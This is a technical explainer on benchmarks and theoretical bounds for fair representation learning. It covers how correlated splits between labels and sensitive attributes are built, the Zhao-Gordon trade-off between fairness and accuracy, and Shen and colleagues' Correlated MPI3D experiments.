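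A researcher can also add the sensitive attribute to ordinary images. CI-MNIST, for example, puts handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and the colour acts as the protected group. Since the researcher assigns the colour after seeing the label, any digit can get either colour. A set of 8,000 digits, half of them positive, therefore gives a split of 8,000 images at every δ, and the limit of 4N/(1 + δ) does not apply.

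A painted attribute, such as the background colour behind a digit, is usually very easy to detect and sits in a separate part of the image, so a method can remove it without changing the digit. Gender in a photograph affects the jaw, hair, skin and clothes, which may also carry information about the label, so a method that works well on colour may fail on gender.

*fAux* (2022) draws a label Y and a protected attribute S from a chosen joint distribution, generates one record to match each, and fuses the two records by concatenation or an outer product. Concatenation places the records side by side, so they are trivial to separate. An outer product multiplies every number in one record by every number in the other, which mixes them completely. By using the same correlation in both versions, a researcher could test whether a method depends on S and Y being easy to separate.

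### Undersampling real data

The third option is to start with real photographs or records and discard examples until the four cells have the chosen sizes. This keeps the complexity of real data, but the smallest cell limits the size of the split. In CelebA, about 1,800 of the 29,983 blond images (6%) show men. A split with half men, half blond people and no correlation needs four equal cells, so it can have at most about 7,200 images, less than 4% of the dataset.

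The maximum size of the split also depends on the direction of the correlation. If women are more often blond than men, as in the full dataset, the 1,800 images of blond men fill one of the small cells, and a split with δ = 0.6 can have up to 18,000 images. If men are more often blond, those images must fill a large cell, and the maximum falls to 4,500. The formula 4N/(1 + δ) holds only when all four cells have the same number of available images.

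Undersampling also controls only the two chosen attributes. Blond men may differ from blond women in age, hair length or make-up, and drawing at random within each cell preserves these differences. The researcher could balance more attributes, but each added yes/no attribute doubles the number of cells, and the scarcest ones soon have no images. Creager and colleagues chose "Chubby", "Eyeglasses" and "Male" as their sensitive attributes in CelebA because these correlate only weakly with one another. They note that all three correlate strongly with other attributes.

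All three ways of building a split change how many examples there are of each combination, but δ does not affect what the examples within a combination look like. In the terms of Jones and colleagues, the base-rate gap is a prevalence disparity. The splits do not test how well a method works when the same condition looks different in two groups, or when annotators make more mistakes about one group.

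### Tabular generators

Synthetic table generators can produce those other disparities because the researcher writes the equations for every column. Baumann, Castelnovo and others published a widely used one, Bias on Demand, in 2023. Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), includes the supplementary material for Bias on Demand.

*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses equations of this kind for an imaginary lender. A weighted coin flip assigns each applicant to group 0 or 1. Salary is a random draw from a gamma distribution, minus a fixed amount for members of group 1. City zone and a hidden creditworthiness score can carry similar penalties, and the true label is 1 if the score exceeds a threshold. These penalties represent historical bias, which affects people's actual circumstances. The generator can then distort the recorded salary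 or label to represent measurement bias.

With synthetic data, the researcher has both the true label and the recorded one, so they can train a method on distorted labels and score it on the true ones. This is impossible with real data such as hospital records. But the researcher can't distinguish historical bias from measurement bias if both produce the same data. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which uses a version of the generator with only yes/no features and 10,000 records per dataset, merges the historical and measurement penalties on the label into one parameter because they are mathematically equivalent.

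The strength of the correlation is harder to control in these tables because the settings are penalties on salaries or scores, and the base-rate gap depends on all of them together. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) used Bias on Demand to generate 30,000 records and tested six configurations. They tried different settings until the fairness measures showed strong bias. This gives a hard test, but δ does not rise in equal steps with everything else fixed.

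Singh (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation*, generates the probability that a person gets a job from a logistic formula that adds up points for experience, education and skill, plus a bonus γ for gender and another for race. The gender bonus is 0.5 in the low-bias datasets and 1.8 in the high-bias ones. The effect of a given bonus depends on the person's chance without it. A bonus of 0.5 raises a 50% chance to 62%, a gap of 12 percentage points, but raises a 4.7% chance to 7.6%, a gap of 3 points. The overall gap therefore depends on how many people there are at each starting chance.

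One of Singh's low-bias datasets also gives the favoured gender more education (0.6 levels) and a higher skill score (8 points out of 100). Before the generator clips out-of-range values, these advantages add 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.035 × 8 = 0.70 to the formula, more than the bias itself (γ = 0.5). The value of γ alone therefore understates the link between gender and jobs in that dataset.

Setting the bias parameter to zero does not guarantee a base-rate gap of zero. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates loan applications from two groups in 16 scenarios, which combine two settings. One setting raises the privileged group's scores and lowers the protected group's by the same percentage (0, 40, 50 or 60%), and the other sets the privileged group's share of the population (50 to 80%). In the scenario described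 as having no explicit bias, the privileged group still has a wealth between 50 and 89, against 30 to 59 for the protected group, and 90% of the privileged group have jobs, against 70% of the protected group. The simulation also flips 5% of the labels at random, which shrinks any base-rate gap by a tenth.

*Introducing a Family of Synthetic Datasets for Research on Bias* (Blanzeisky, 2021) describes tables with 18 interacting features and an adjustable level of bias. It measures bias by disparate impact, the ratio of the two groups' positive rates. A ratio of one half could mean rates of 40% and 80%, a gap of 0.40, or rates of 1% and 2%, a gap of 0.01.

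The simplest remedy is to combine the two approaches. A generator can produce any number of records, so the researcher can generate a large pool, count the records in each of the four cells, and sample from them with the recipe above. The generator then determines what the records in each cell look like, and the sampling sets δ exactly.

### Testing a published recipe

Creager and colleagues built one of the first image benchmarks of this kind, DSpritesUnfair, by resampling dSprites so that shape and horizontal position correlate. They number the shapes 0 (square), 1 (ellipse) and 2 (heart) and the columns 0 to 31, and sample each pair with a probability proportional to

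shape/3 + (column/32)³.

All other properties stay uniform. They then turn shape and position into yes/no attributes. The shape attribute separates squares from the other two shapes, and the position attribute is 1 for columns above 16. In their main test, shape is the sensitive attribute and position is the label. They describe the correlation as positive, which would mean that higher-numbered shapes tend to lie further to the right.

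The formula implies the opposite. The table adds up the weights for each shape on both sides of the cut-off.

| Shape | Total weight, columns 0–16 | Total weight, columns 17–31 | Share on the right | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (0) | 0.56 | 6.94 | 92% | 14% |
| Ellipse (1) | 6.23 | 11.94 | 66% | 33% |
| Heart (2) | 11.90 | 16.94 | 59% | 53% |

About 92% of squares lie on the right, compared with 61% of the other shapes combined. The base-rate gap is 0.31 and φ is about −0.23.

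For a square, the shape term is zero, so the weight depends only on the column, and cubing the column term puts nearly all of the weight on the right. For a heart, the formula adds 2/3 to every column, which spreads the weight much more evenly across the columns. Shapes with higher numbers get a larger constant, so their positions are less skewed to the right.

The same holds for any sum of two increasing weights. Take two shapes with weights f₁ < f₂ and two columns with weights g₁ < g₂. The association is positive if the matching pairs (low with low, high with high) have a larger product than the mismatched pairs. But

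(f₁ + g₁)(f₂ + g₂) − (f₁ + g₂)(f₂ + g₁) = −(f₂ − f₁)(g₂ − g₁),

which is always negative. Since this is true for every pair of shapes and every pair of columns, no choice of cut-offs can make the correlation positive. Multiplying the two weights would not help either, because it makes the properties independent.

A sum also limits how strong the correlation can get. If the researcher splits each property into two groups with the same number of values, φ cannot fall below −1/3, whatever the exponents. A benchmark that needs a correlation of 0.6 or 0.9 cannot use this kind of formula with such a split.

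The details of the numbering change the size of the correlation but not its sign. Creager's later thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), contains the same formula with a cut-off that includes column 16, which puts 94% of squares and 64% of other shapes on the right and gives a φ of about −0.22. If the numbering in the formula started at 1 instead of 0, φ would be only about −0.08. The code that generated the images may differ from the printed formula, so we can't determine from the formula alone what correlation the models were trained on.

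The sign of the correlation probably matters little for the conclusions, because renaming the groups would reverse it and a method that hides shape faces the same task either way. The strength and the group sizes matter more. A φ of 0.23 is a fairly mild test, and squares make up only 14% of the images, so a classifier could misclassify many of them and lose little overall accuracy.

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reuses the name DSpritesUnfair for different data. In a chosen share of the images, squares are always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the rest are random. When that share is 10%, the rule holds for 40% of the dataset, because a third of the random images follow it by chance. This is the mixture described earlier, applied to attributes with three values. Unlike the sum, it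 can produce any strength of correlation up to a perfect one.

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022), in *SoFaiR*, also call their dataset DSprites-Unfair, but the sensitive attribute is the quadrant of the circle in which the object's orientation falls. Their weight is

1 + 10 · [ (orientation/40)³ + (shape/3)³ ],

where orientation runs from 0 to 39 and shape from 0 to 2. This is again a sum of increasing terms, so the association is negative. The shape numbered 2 makes up 62% of the images in the first quadrant and 40% in the last. Gitiaux and Rangwala report only that the weights create a correlation, without giving a sign, so the formula does not contradict them on that point. But they also state that every property except shape is uniform, and the printed weights put 48% of all images in the last quadrant and 12% in the first. The sensitive groups are therefore of very different sizes, which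 affects both φ and plain accuracy.

Both datasets would have a positive correlation if the weight were 1 plus a positive constant times the product of the two increasing terms. The weights of the two matching pairs would then always have a larger product than the weights of the two mismatched pairs. But the margins would still be uneven, and the researcher would still have to calculate δ afterwards. With two yes/no attributes, it is simpler to choose the four cell counts directly.

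## How much accuracy must be lost when the label is correlated with the sensitive attribute?

When researchers choose δ themselves, they can calculate the minimum loss of accuracy on the label Y from δ alone, before training a model. A method that loses more than this minimum has discarded information it could have kept.

### The bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the basic result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Suppose a predictor satisfies statistical parity, meaning it predicts "yes" for the same share q of each group. Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' base rates, and Err₀ and Err₁ the predictor's error rates on each group.

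Within one group, every false positive adds a "yes" that the true labels lack, and every false negative removes one. The distance between q and the group's base rate is therefore the difference between the two kinds of error, as shares of the group, while the error rate is their sum. A difference cannot exceed a sum, so

|p₀ − q| ≤ Err₀ and |p₁ − q| ≤ Err₁.

Because q is the same number for both groups, the two distances to q must together cover the gap between the base rates:

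δ = |p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≤ Err₀ + Err₁.

The two groups' error rates sum to at least δ, so at least one of them is δ/2 or more. The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it holds for any encoder, model or amount of data.

The invented bank has a δ of 0.23. Its Classifier 2, which satisfies statistical parity, misclassifies 16.7% of the experienced applicants and 26% of the young ones, so its two error rates sum to 0.43. A bank that knew in advance who would repay could do better, but its error rates would still sum to at least 0.23 if it preselected equal shares of both groups.

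The bound counts both groups equally, whatever their size, so it constrains the overall error rate only weakly when one group is small. If group 1 makes up 5% of the population and δ is 0.6, a predictor can be right about everyone in group 0 and wrong about 60% of group 1, with an overall error rate of 3%.

### When the representation hides S only partly

If the groups' distributions of Z are a distance α apart, the shares of positive predictions, q₀ and q₁, can differ by up to α. The chain then has one more link:

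δ ≤ |p₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − p₁| ≤ Err₀ + α + Err₁,

so Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ δ − α. For a particular predictor, its measured parity gap can take the place of α.

Zhao and Gordon tested this on Adult, with gender as S. They trained a network to predict income together with an adversary to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer, and increased the weight on the adversary's loss. In their version of the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so δ is 0.197. The table compares the errors they measured with the floor, which is δ minus the parity gap.

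| Weight of the adversary | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap | Floor on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The bound explains little of the rise in errors, though Zhao and Gordon read the rise as confirmation of the theory. The errors are far above the floor throughout, because income is hard to predict from census answers. Up to a weight of 5, the network removed most of the parity gap and added only 0.020 to its errors. It could do this by reversing its decisions on people whose chance of a high income was close to 50%, since it was often wrong about them anyway. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 0.065 to the errors but hardly changed the parity gap or the floor, so that loss probably comes from the training method.

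### The ceiling in a balanced split

In the balanced split from the previous section, half of all labels are positive and the groups are equal in size, so balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy, which is 1 minus the average of the two error rates. The bound therefore becomes

balanced accuracy on Y ≤ 1 − (δ − α)/2,

with no limit once α reaches δ. The table gives this ceiling for the six values of δ that Shen and colleagues used in their Correlated MPI3D benchmark. The fourth column is a looser limit from their own theory, and the last is the least that Z must reveal about S if it predicts Y perfectly. The paragraphs after the table explain both.

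| δ | Ceiling on Y, S fully hidden (α = 0) | Ceiling on Y, α = 0.2 | Looser limit on Y, α = 0 | Lowest possible balanced accuracy on S if Z predicts Y perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 90% | 92% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 100% |

The best possible probe for S has a balanced accuracy of 1/2 + α/2. Substituting this into the ceiling eliminates α and shows that the balanced accuracy on Y can exceed that of the best probe for S by at most (1 − δ)/2. At δ = 0.6, for example, the difference can be at most 20 percentage points. If the measured difference exceeds this limit by more than sampling error, the probe for S was too weak, and S is more predictable from Z than the probe's accuracy suggests.

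### How an encoder can reach the ceiling

An encoder can reach the accuracy ceiling exactly. In the split of 8,000 images with δ = 0.6, 3,200 of the 4,000 images in group 0 have Y = 1, compared with 800 of the 4,000 in group 1. Suppose the encoder outputs a single bit Z that copies Y, except that it changes 1,200 of the positives in group 0 to 0 and 1,200 of the negatives in group 1 to 1. Each group then has 2,000 images with Z = 1 and 2,000 with Z = 0, so Z is independent of S. Z differs from Y in 2,400 of the 8,000 images, which gives an accuracy of 70%. In general, the encoder changes the bit for a share δ/2 of each group, or (δ − α)/2 if it may leave the groups a distance α apart.

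These errors differ between the groups. A predictor that outputs Z correctly classifies 62.5% of the positives in group 0 and all of them in group 1, and it misclassifies none of the negatives in group 0 and 37.5% of those in group 1. The encoder could instead leave group 0 unchanged and change 2,400 negatives in group 1. This would hide S equally well with the same total error, but all the errors would fall on group 1.

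To make these changes, the encoder must be able to read both Y and S from the input, and the owner must know during training that Y is the label to preserve. It may seem odd that hiding S requires knowing it. But suppose that the encoder can see only Y. Group s then has the distribution

P(Z = z | S = s) = p_s · P(Z = z | Y = 1) + (1 − p_s) · P(Z = z | Y = 0),

and the two groups differ at z by δ · |P(Z = z | Y = 1) − P(Z = z | Y = 0)|. For any δ above 0, this is zero everywhere only if Z has the same distribution for both labels, which means that Z carries no information about Y. The ceiling falls from 1 − δ/2 to 50%. An encoder can hide S cheaply only by treating the groups differently, so low subgroup separability does not make the task easier when the label itself gives S away.

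Rendered images show an object's shape and colour clearly, so an encoder can extract both attributes. The condition that the encoder knows the label is harder to meet. Shen and colleagues train their encoder without labels, so the accuracy ceiling is a best case for their method.

### The looser limit, and uneven groups

Shen and colleagues have a trade-off theorem of their own, which they state for representations that serve unknown tasks. They call Z β-discriminative if the distributions of Z for positive and for negative cases are at least 1 − β apart in total variation distance. The best predictor of Y then has a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − β/2, so a small β means that Z predicts Y well. Their Theorem 5 gives the smallest possible β in terms of α, the two base rates and the group sizes. With the phi coefficient from the previous section, their long formula shortens to

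β ≥ φ² · (1 − α/δ).

In the balanced split, |φ| = δ, so β ≥ δ² − δα, and the balanced accuracy on Y is at most 1 − (δ² − δα)/2. This bound is correct but not tight. Zhao and Gordon's argument gives β ≥ δ − α, which is larger by a factor of 1/δ. At δ = 0.6 with S fully hidden, a balanced accuracy of 75% on Y would satisfy Theorem 5, but no encoder can achieve it.

The two limits are closer when the margins are uneven. With S fully hidden, the encoder has to give both groups the same share of positives, and its best choice is always one of the two base rates. Write p_low and p_high for these rates and p for the overall rate. The highest possible balanced accuracy on Y is then

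1 − ½ · min( 1 − p_low/p , 1 − (1 − p_high)/(1 − p) ).

φ² is the product of the two terms in the bracket, and a product of two numbers between 0 and 1 never exceeds the smaller one, so Theorem 5 always gives the looser limit.

For blond hair in CelebA, with rates of 24% for women, 2% for men and 14.8% overall, the ceiling on balanced accuracy is about 95% by either formula. The encoder reaches it by marking 24% of the men as blond. Every truly blond person keeps the label, so the encoder misclassifies 22% of the men and none of the women. The loss looks small because most people in the dataset are not blond, so these men add only 11 points to the overall false-positive rate. On an imbalanced dataset, a high balanced accuracy can therefore hide a high error rate for one group.

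### Reading the bound backwards

The same inequality limits how well anyone can hide S without damaging Y. Rearranged, it is

α ≥ δ − (Err₀ + Err₁).

If Z predicts Y perfectly, then α ≥ δ, and the best probe predicts S with a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + δ)/2, as in the first section's example of the bank's repayment label. If Z predicts Y with 95% accuracy in the balanced split at δ = 0.6, the error rates sum to 0.1, so α is at least 0.5 and the best probe's balanced accuracy is at least 75%. If a probe does much better than this minimum, Z contains more information about S than it needs to predict Y this accurately.

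### Why an unrelated label has no floor

If a label W is independent of S, its base-rate gap is zero, and so is the lower bound on the errors. An encoder that outputs Z = W keeps W perfectly and reveals nothing about S. If W is independent of the pair (S, Y), an encoder can also keep W while predicting Y as accurately as independence from S allows. It outputs W together with the altered copy of Y described above, and ignores W when choosing which copies of Y to change. Z is then independent of S.

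The condition has to hold for S and Y jointly. In the previous section's example, W is 1 exactly when S and Y differ, so W and Y together determine S, and an encoder that hides S must lose information about W or Y.

If the encoder can reliably determine W from the image, any accuracy lost on W in a clean split therefore comes from the method's objective, the limits of its network, or too little training data. Jones and colleagues prove that if it cannot, and the test data share the bias of the training data, hiding S can reduce accuracy even without a base-rate gap, for example when the same condition looks different in the two groups.

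### What a fair and informative representation guarantees

Hiding S does not by itself prevent unequal errors, as in the coin-flip example in the first section. But when the groups are the same size, the Z in that example predicts Y no better than chance over the whole population, so β is 1. Shen and colleagues show that a small β rules out such cases.

In the simplest case, α and β are both zero, so each value of z belongs to only one label and both groups have the same distribution of Z. The distributions still match when restricted to the values that belong to Y = 1, so Z is independent of S among people who share a label. Statistical parity and equalised odds therefore both hold, whatever predictor the user applies to Z.

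For small positive α and β, Shen and colleagues show that seven fairness measures are each at most C · max(α, β), where C depends on the measure, the base rates and the group sizes. The measures are the parity gap, the gap in true-positive rates, the gap in false-positive rates, the average of those two gaps, and three measures of calibration. Calibration means that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label in both groups.

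The exact bound for the error-rate gaps is the worst case over all predictors and all representations that satisfy the two conditions. Some representation with only three yes/no components provably always attains this worst case, so the bound can be found by solving a linear program with 32 variables. The calibration measures need four components and 64 variables.

Correlation weakens this guarantee, so it is most useful for labels with little connection to S. In the balanced split β is at least δ − α, so the larger of α and β is at least δ/2, and the bound on each measure grows with it. The three calibration measures also cannot fall below δ/2 for any predictor, because the labels themselves are unequal. On Adult, probes for the strongest setting of Shen and colleagues' method predicted gender with 57% balanced accuracy and income with 68%. The theory then guaranteed a parity gap of at most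 0.146, and the measured gap was 0.029. The bound on the gap in true-positive rates was 1, which rules nothing out, but the measured gap was 0.038.

### Requiring independence only within each label

The main reply to the bound is that full independence is the wrong goal. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) requires independence only among people with the same label (Z ⊥ S | Y), the condition that the first section linked to equalised odds. Z = Y satisfies this condition, because Z is then constant among people who share a label and cannot reveal their group. Perfect accuracy is therefore compatible with the condition at every δ.

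CFAIR trains two adversaries to predict S from Z, one on the positive cases and one on the negative cases. It balances their losses and the loss for predicting Y so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. On Adult, CFAIR almost removed the difference between men's and women's error rates, which stayed at about 0.12 for the other methods. But it raised the sum of the two rates considerably, because only a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes and the balanced loss gives extra weight to errors on them. On COMPAS, where 47% of the labels are positive, CFAIR lost less accuracy than the other debiasing methods.

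S can still be predicted from Z under this condition. If Z depends on S only through Y, the mixture formula above applies again, and the distance between the groups is exactly α = δ(1 − β). Z reveals no more about S than the label does, but if Z predicts Y perfectly, it reveals just as much, and S can be predicted with a balanced accuracy of (1 + δ)/2. The parity gap can also be as large as δ. Zhao and colleagues present this as a strength, since the method cannot make the gap larger than it already is in the labels. However, a user who wants equal selection rates may not get them, and an owner who promised to conceal gender may still reveal it.

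The condition requires Y during training and protects only that label. Independence given loan repayment, for example, does not guarantee anything about the error rates of a model that predicts income. Z = Y also satisfies the condition, so the encoder can pass on any disparity that annotation introduced into the recorded labels.

Finally, equalised odds can itself cost accuracy when Y is harder to predict in one group, because a predictor can't then do better in the easier group than it can in the harder one. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, turn this into a ceiling on accuracy:

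m + (1 − m) · d,

where m is the share of the more common label. To find d, take the total variation distance between the records with positive and with negative labels in each group, and use the smaller of the two. If the inputs determine Y in both groups, d is 1 and the ceiling is 100%, so the condition costs nothing on clean rendered images. The table shows their estimates for three real datasets.

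| Dataset | Ceiling without a fairness constraint | Ceiling under exact equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 80.1% | 69.5% |
| Law School | 81.4% | 72.4% |
| Adult | 91.4% | 89.0% |

These are upper limits on accuracy, so the accuracy actually lost to the constraint may be larger or smaller than the difference between the columns. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some data sources with uncertain labels, no predictor with equal true-positive rates across groups can achieve more than trivial accuracy.

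### The exact curve

The ceiling 1 − (δ − α)/2 assumes that the input determines Y. Real data don't satisfy this assumption, so the best achievable accuracy at each level of α forms a curve below this line. Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, compute the curve without training an encoder. They prove that records in the same group with the same probability of a positive label can be treated as one kind, and that in an optimal representation each value of z needs to come from at most one kind in each group. The problem therefore reduces to pairing the probabilities in one group with those in the other.

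For perfect hiding, finding the smallest possible loss of accuracy is a linear program closely related to optimal transport, the problem of moving goods between places at the lowest cost. The construction for 8,000 images is a simple case. It pairs positives in group 0 with positives in group 1 as far as possible, does the same for negatives, and then has to pair the leftover positives of group 0 with the leftover negatives of group 1. Kozdoba and colleagues found that FNF, an encoder with guaranteed fairness, fell short of their curve, so some of the accuracy lost by existing methods is avoidable.

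*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best possible tradeoff between fairness and accuracy for classifiers that know each person's group. It uses only the group and an estimated probability of a positive label. Without a constraint, the best classifier predicts a positive label when this probability is at least 1/2. To reduce the parity gap, it shifts each group's threshold by λ/(2π), where π is that group's share of the population. The threshold goes up for the group with more positive predictions and down for the other. A search over λ finds the value that gives the permitted gap. The decisions that change first are for people whose probabilities are closest to 1/2, so the first reductions in the gap lose less accuracy than later reductions of the same size.

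Sharma and colleagues study classifiers, but their curve also holds for representations when there is one known yes/no label. A classifier's output is a one-bit representation, and the distance between the groups' distributions of that bit is the parity gap. Conversely, any predictor built on Z has a parity gap of at most α. Consistent with this, Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* that a classifier already constrained to be fair typically kept its accuracy when its features also had to be independent of S. But a single bit is useless for any other task, so hiding S while serving several labels can lose more accuracy than this curve suggests.

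The exact trade-off is harder to find for equalised odds. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds the trade-off curve for many fairness measures from any sufficiently good estimate of the probability of a positive label, but its method handles one measure at a time, and equalised odds consists of two. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) designs representations under that constraint, balancing usefulness against both compression and fairness. For statistical parity, *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how much task information a representation can keep when it may reveal only a limited amount about S, and analyses how tight the bounds are in special cases.

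## What happens to correlated and unrelated attributes as the correlation rises?

A real encoder may lose more accuracy than the bound requires, and it may reduce accuracy on labels that the bound does not affect. Shen and colleagues tested for both problems with Correlated MPI3D, a set of photographs in which one label is correlated with the sensitive attribute and two others are not.

### The photographs and the six splits

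The real-world version of MPI3D contains 1,036,800 photographs of a robot arm holding an object, one for every combination of six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions on each of the arm's two axes. *Representation Disentaglement via Regularization by Causal Identification* (2023) notes that the photographs come from three cameras and have sensor noise, blur and changes in lighting. This makes them messier than the rendered shapes in dSprites.

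Shen and colleagues used an object's colour as the sensitive attribute S, its shape as the correlated label Y, and its size and background colour as the unrelated labels. In the data marketplace from the first section, object colour would correspond to gender, shape to a label such as income that differs between men and women, and size and background colour to labels unrelated to gender.

The six splits have 7,680 images each and base-rate gaps δ of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. As in the earlier recipe, the two colours' rates of the positive shape always sum to 1. If both colours are equally common, the split at δ = 0.6 has 3,072 images in each large cell and 768 in each small one. The small cells have 384 images each at δ = 0.8 and are empty at δ = 1.

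The pool was large enough to keep this size at every δ. No cell needs more than 3,840 photographs, and MPI3D has 19,200 for each pairing of colour and shape, even if a researcher keeps only two values of each of the four attributes.

### How the encoder trains without labels

The encoder is a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers. It trains without the shape, size or background labels, and its loss has two parts:

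L = L_rec + λ · MMD².

L_rec measures how badly a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the photograph from Z. Minimising it pushes the encoder to keep everything in the image, including colour. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between the two colour groups' distributions of Z, and λ is the weight of this penalty.

The penalty compares pairs of images. In the code that Shen and colleagues published, *2021 fair representation*, the default similarity of two vectors a distance d apart is 1/(1 + d²/2). This is 1 for identical vectors, 1/3 at a distance of 2 and about 0.02 at a distance of 10. Then

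MMD² = (average similarity within group 0) + (average similarity within group 1) − 2 · (average similarity between the groups).

If the groups have the same distribution, a vector is on average as similar to the other group's vectors as to its own group's, so the terms cancel.

Shen and colleagues adjust the weight λ during training until the distance is close to zero. This is useful when δ varies, because a weight strong enough for a highly correlated split could remove more than necessary from an uncorrelated one.

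A small MMD² does not guarantee that Z hides colour. Suppose Z takes only two values, 2 apart, and the first value occurs in 60% of one colour group and 40% of the other. A probe can then predict colour with 60% balanced accuracy, although MMD² is only 0.05. If the two values are 0.1 apart and each colour always has its own value, MMD² is 0.01, but a good enough probe can predict colour perfectly. An encoder can therefore reduce the penalty without removing any information, by squeezing Z into a small region, so the probe's score is better evidence than the penalty of whether Z hides colour.

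The penalty printed in the repository's README also seems to contain a mistake. It squares the distances within each group but not those between groups, so it does not return zero when the groups are identical. If Z takes two values a distance of 2 apart, and each is equally common in both groups, the function returns −0.17. In this example, it reaches zero only when the groups' distributions are 0.38 apart in total variation, which would let a probe predict colour with 69% balanced accuracy. The scripts that produced the published results may use a correct version, and the results for the uncorrelated split suggest that any such mistake did little harm there.

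### Results without correlation

At δ = 0, probes predicted colour from Z with 50.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 93.5% when the encoder trained on reconstruction alone. On a test set of 7,680 images, guessing would typically score within about half a point of 50%, so the probes did about as well as guessing. Balanced accuracy was 84.6% for shape, 86.8% for size and 96.1% for background colour. Shen and colleagues trained five encoders and reported means and standard deviations.

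In the theory's terms, a balanced accuracy of 50.7% corresponds to a distance α of 0.014 between the colour groups. If no stronger probe exists, any predictor built on Z has a parity gap of at most 0.014. For reconstruction alone, α is at least 0.87, so a user could build a predictor with a parity gap that large.

Colour is independent of the other three attributes on this split, so removing it did not have to reduce accuracy on them. The representation's accuracy still fell short of 100% by 15.4 points on shape, 13.2 on size and 3.9 on background. The reconstruction task probably explains some of this. The background fills much of the picture, so getting it wrong causes errors in many pixels, whereas confusing two shapes of similar size affects only the pixels around the object's outline. The penalty may also have removed some information about the object along with its colour.

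The shortfall on shape weakens the fairness guarantee, which depends on the larger of α and β. By the definition in the previous section, β is at most 0.31 for shape and 0.08 for background colour, so with equal base rates the guarantee is about four times looser for shape, even though neither attribute is correlated with colour.

Shen and colleagues also ran rival methods on the uncorrelated data, adapting them to train without labels. This matches the case where the owner does not know the users' tasks, but it puts some rivals at a disadvantage because their original designs include a loss for predicting Y. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the rivals would do if the owner knew the label.

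### What changes as δ rises

Shen and colleagues found that as δ rose, shape became steadily harder to predict, while colour became easier. Accuracy on the unrelated attributes, size and background, fell only slightly. They describe the direction of these changes in the text and show how large they were in a plot.

Some of this pattern was unavoidable. The previous section showed that the balanced accuracy on Y can exceed that of the best probe for S by at most (1 − δ)/2. This limit is 50 points at δ = 0, where shape was 33.9 points ahead of colour, and it falls to 40 points at δ = 0.2 and 30 at δ = 0.4. So from δ = 0.4 onwards, shape had to be harder to predict than at δ = 0, colour had to be easier to predict, or both.

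The table shows the two extremes, assuming that the encoder can never do better on shape than the 84.6% it reached without correlation. The encoder could keep colour hidden and do worse on shape, or keep shape at 84.6% and let colour leak.

| δ | Best possible accuracy on shape if colour stays hidden | Lowest possible accuracy on colour if shape stays at 84.6% | Accuracy on colour from the shape prediction alone, if shape errors don't depend on colour |
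|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 84.6% | 50.0% | 56.9% |
| 0.4 | 80.0% | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| 0.6 | 70.0% | 64.6% | 70.8% |
| 0.8 | 60.0% | 74.6% | 77.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

At δ = 0.2 the bound doesn't force any loss, because the encoder already makes enough errors on shape to hide colour. But those errors would have to be distributed across the kinds of object as in the previous section's construction. If the encoder instead misreads the shape of 15.4% of every kind of object, the predicted rates of the positive shape differ between the colours by 0.692 · δ. Anyone can then guess colour from the predicted shape, with the accuracies in the last column.

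The results fall between the extremes, since shape accuracy fell and colour also leaked. A drop in shape accuracy at δ = 0.2 would be due to the method rather than the correlation. At δ = 0.8, the bound means that the changes in shape and colour must total at least 24 points, so a steep change there would not by itself show that the method is poor.

### Why shape suffers more than size and background

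An encoder trained on reconstruction has less and less reason to preserve shape as the correlation rises. Suppose the decoder is scored by squared error on the pixels, and that the two shapes differ in a fixed set of pixels. Without any information about shape, the decoder's best output is the average of the two shapes. The best one-bit code that hides colour, described in the previous section, agrees with the true shape with probability 1 − δ/2. A decoder that receives this bit can remove a share

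(1 − δ)²

of the error that comes from not knowing the shape. The share is 64% at δ = 0.2, 16% at δ = 0.6 and 4% at δ = 0.8.

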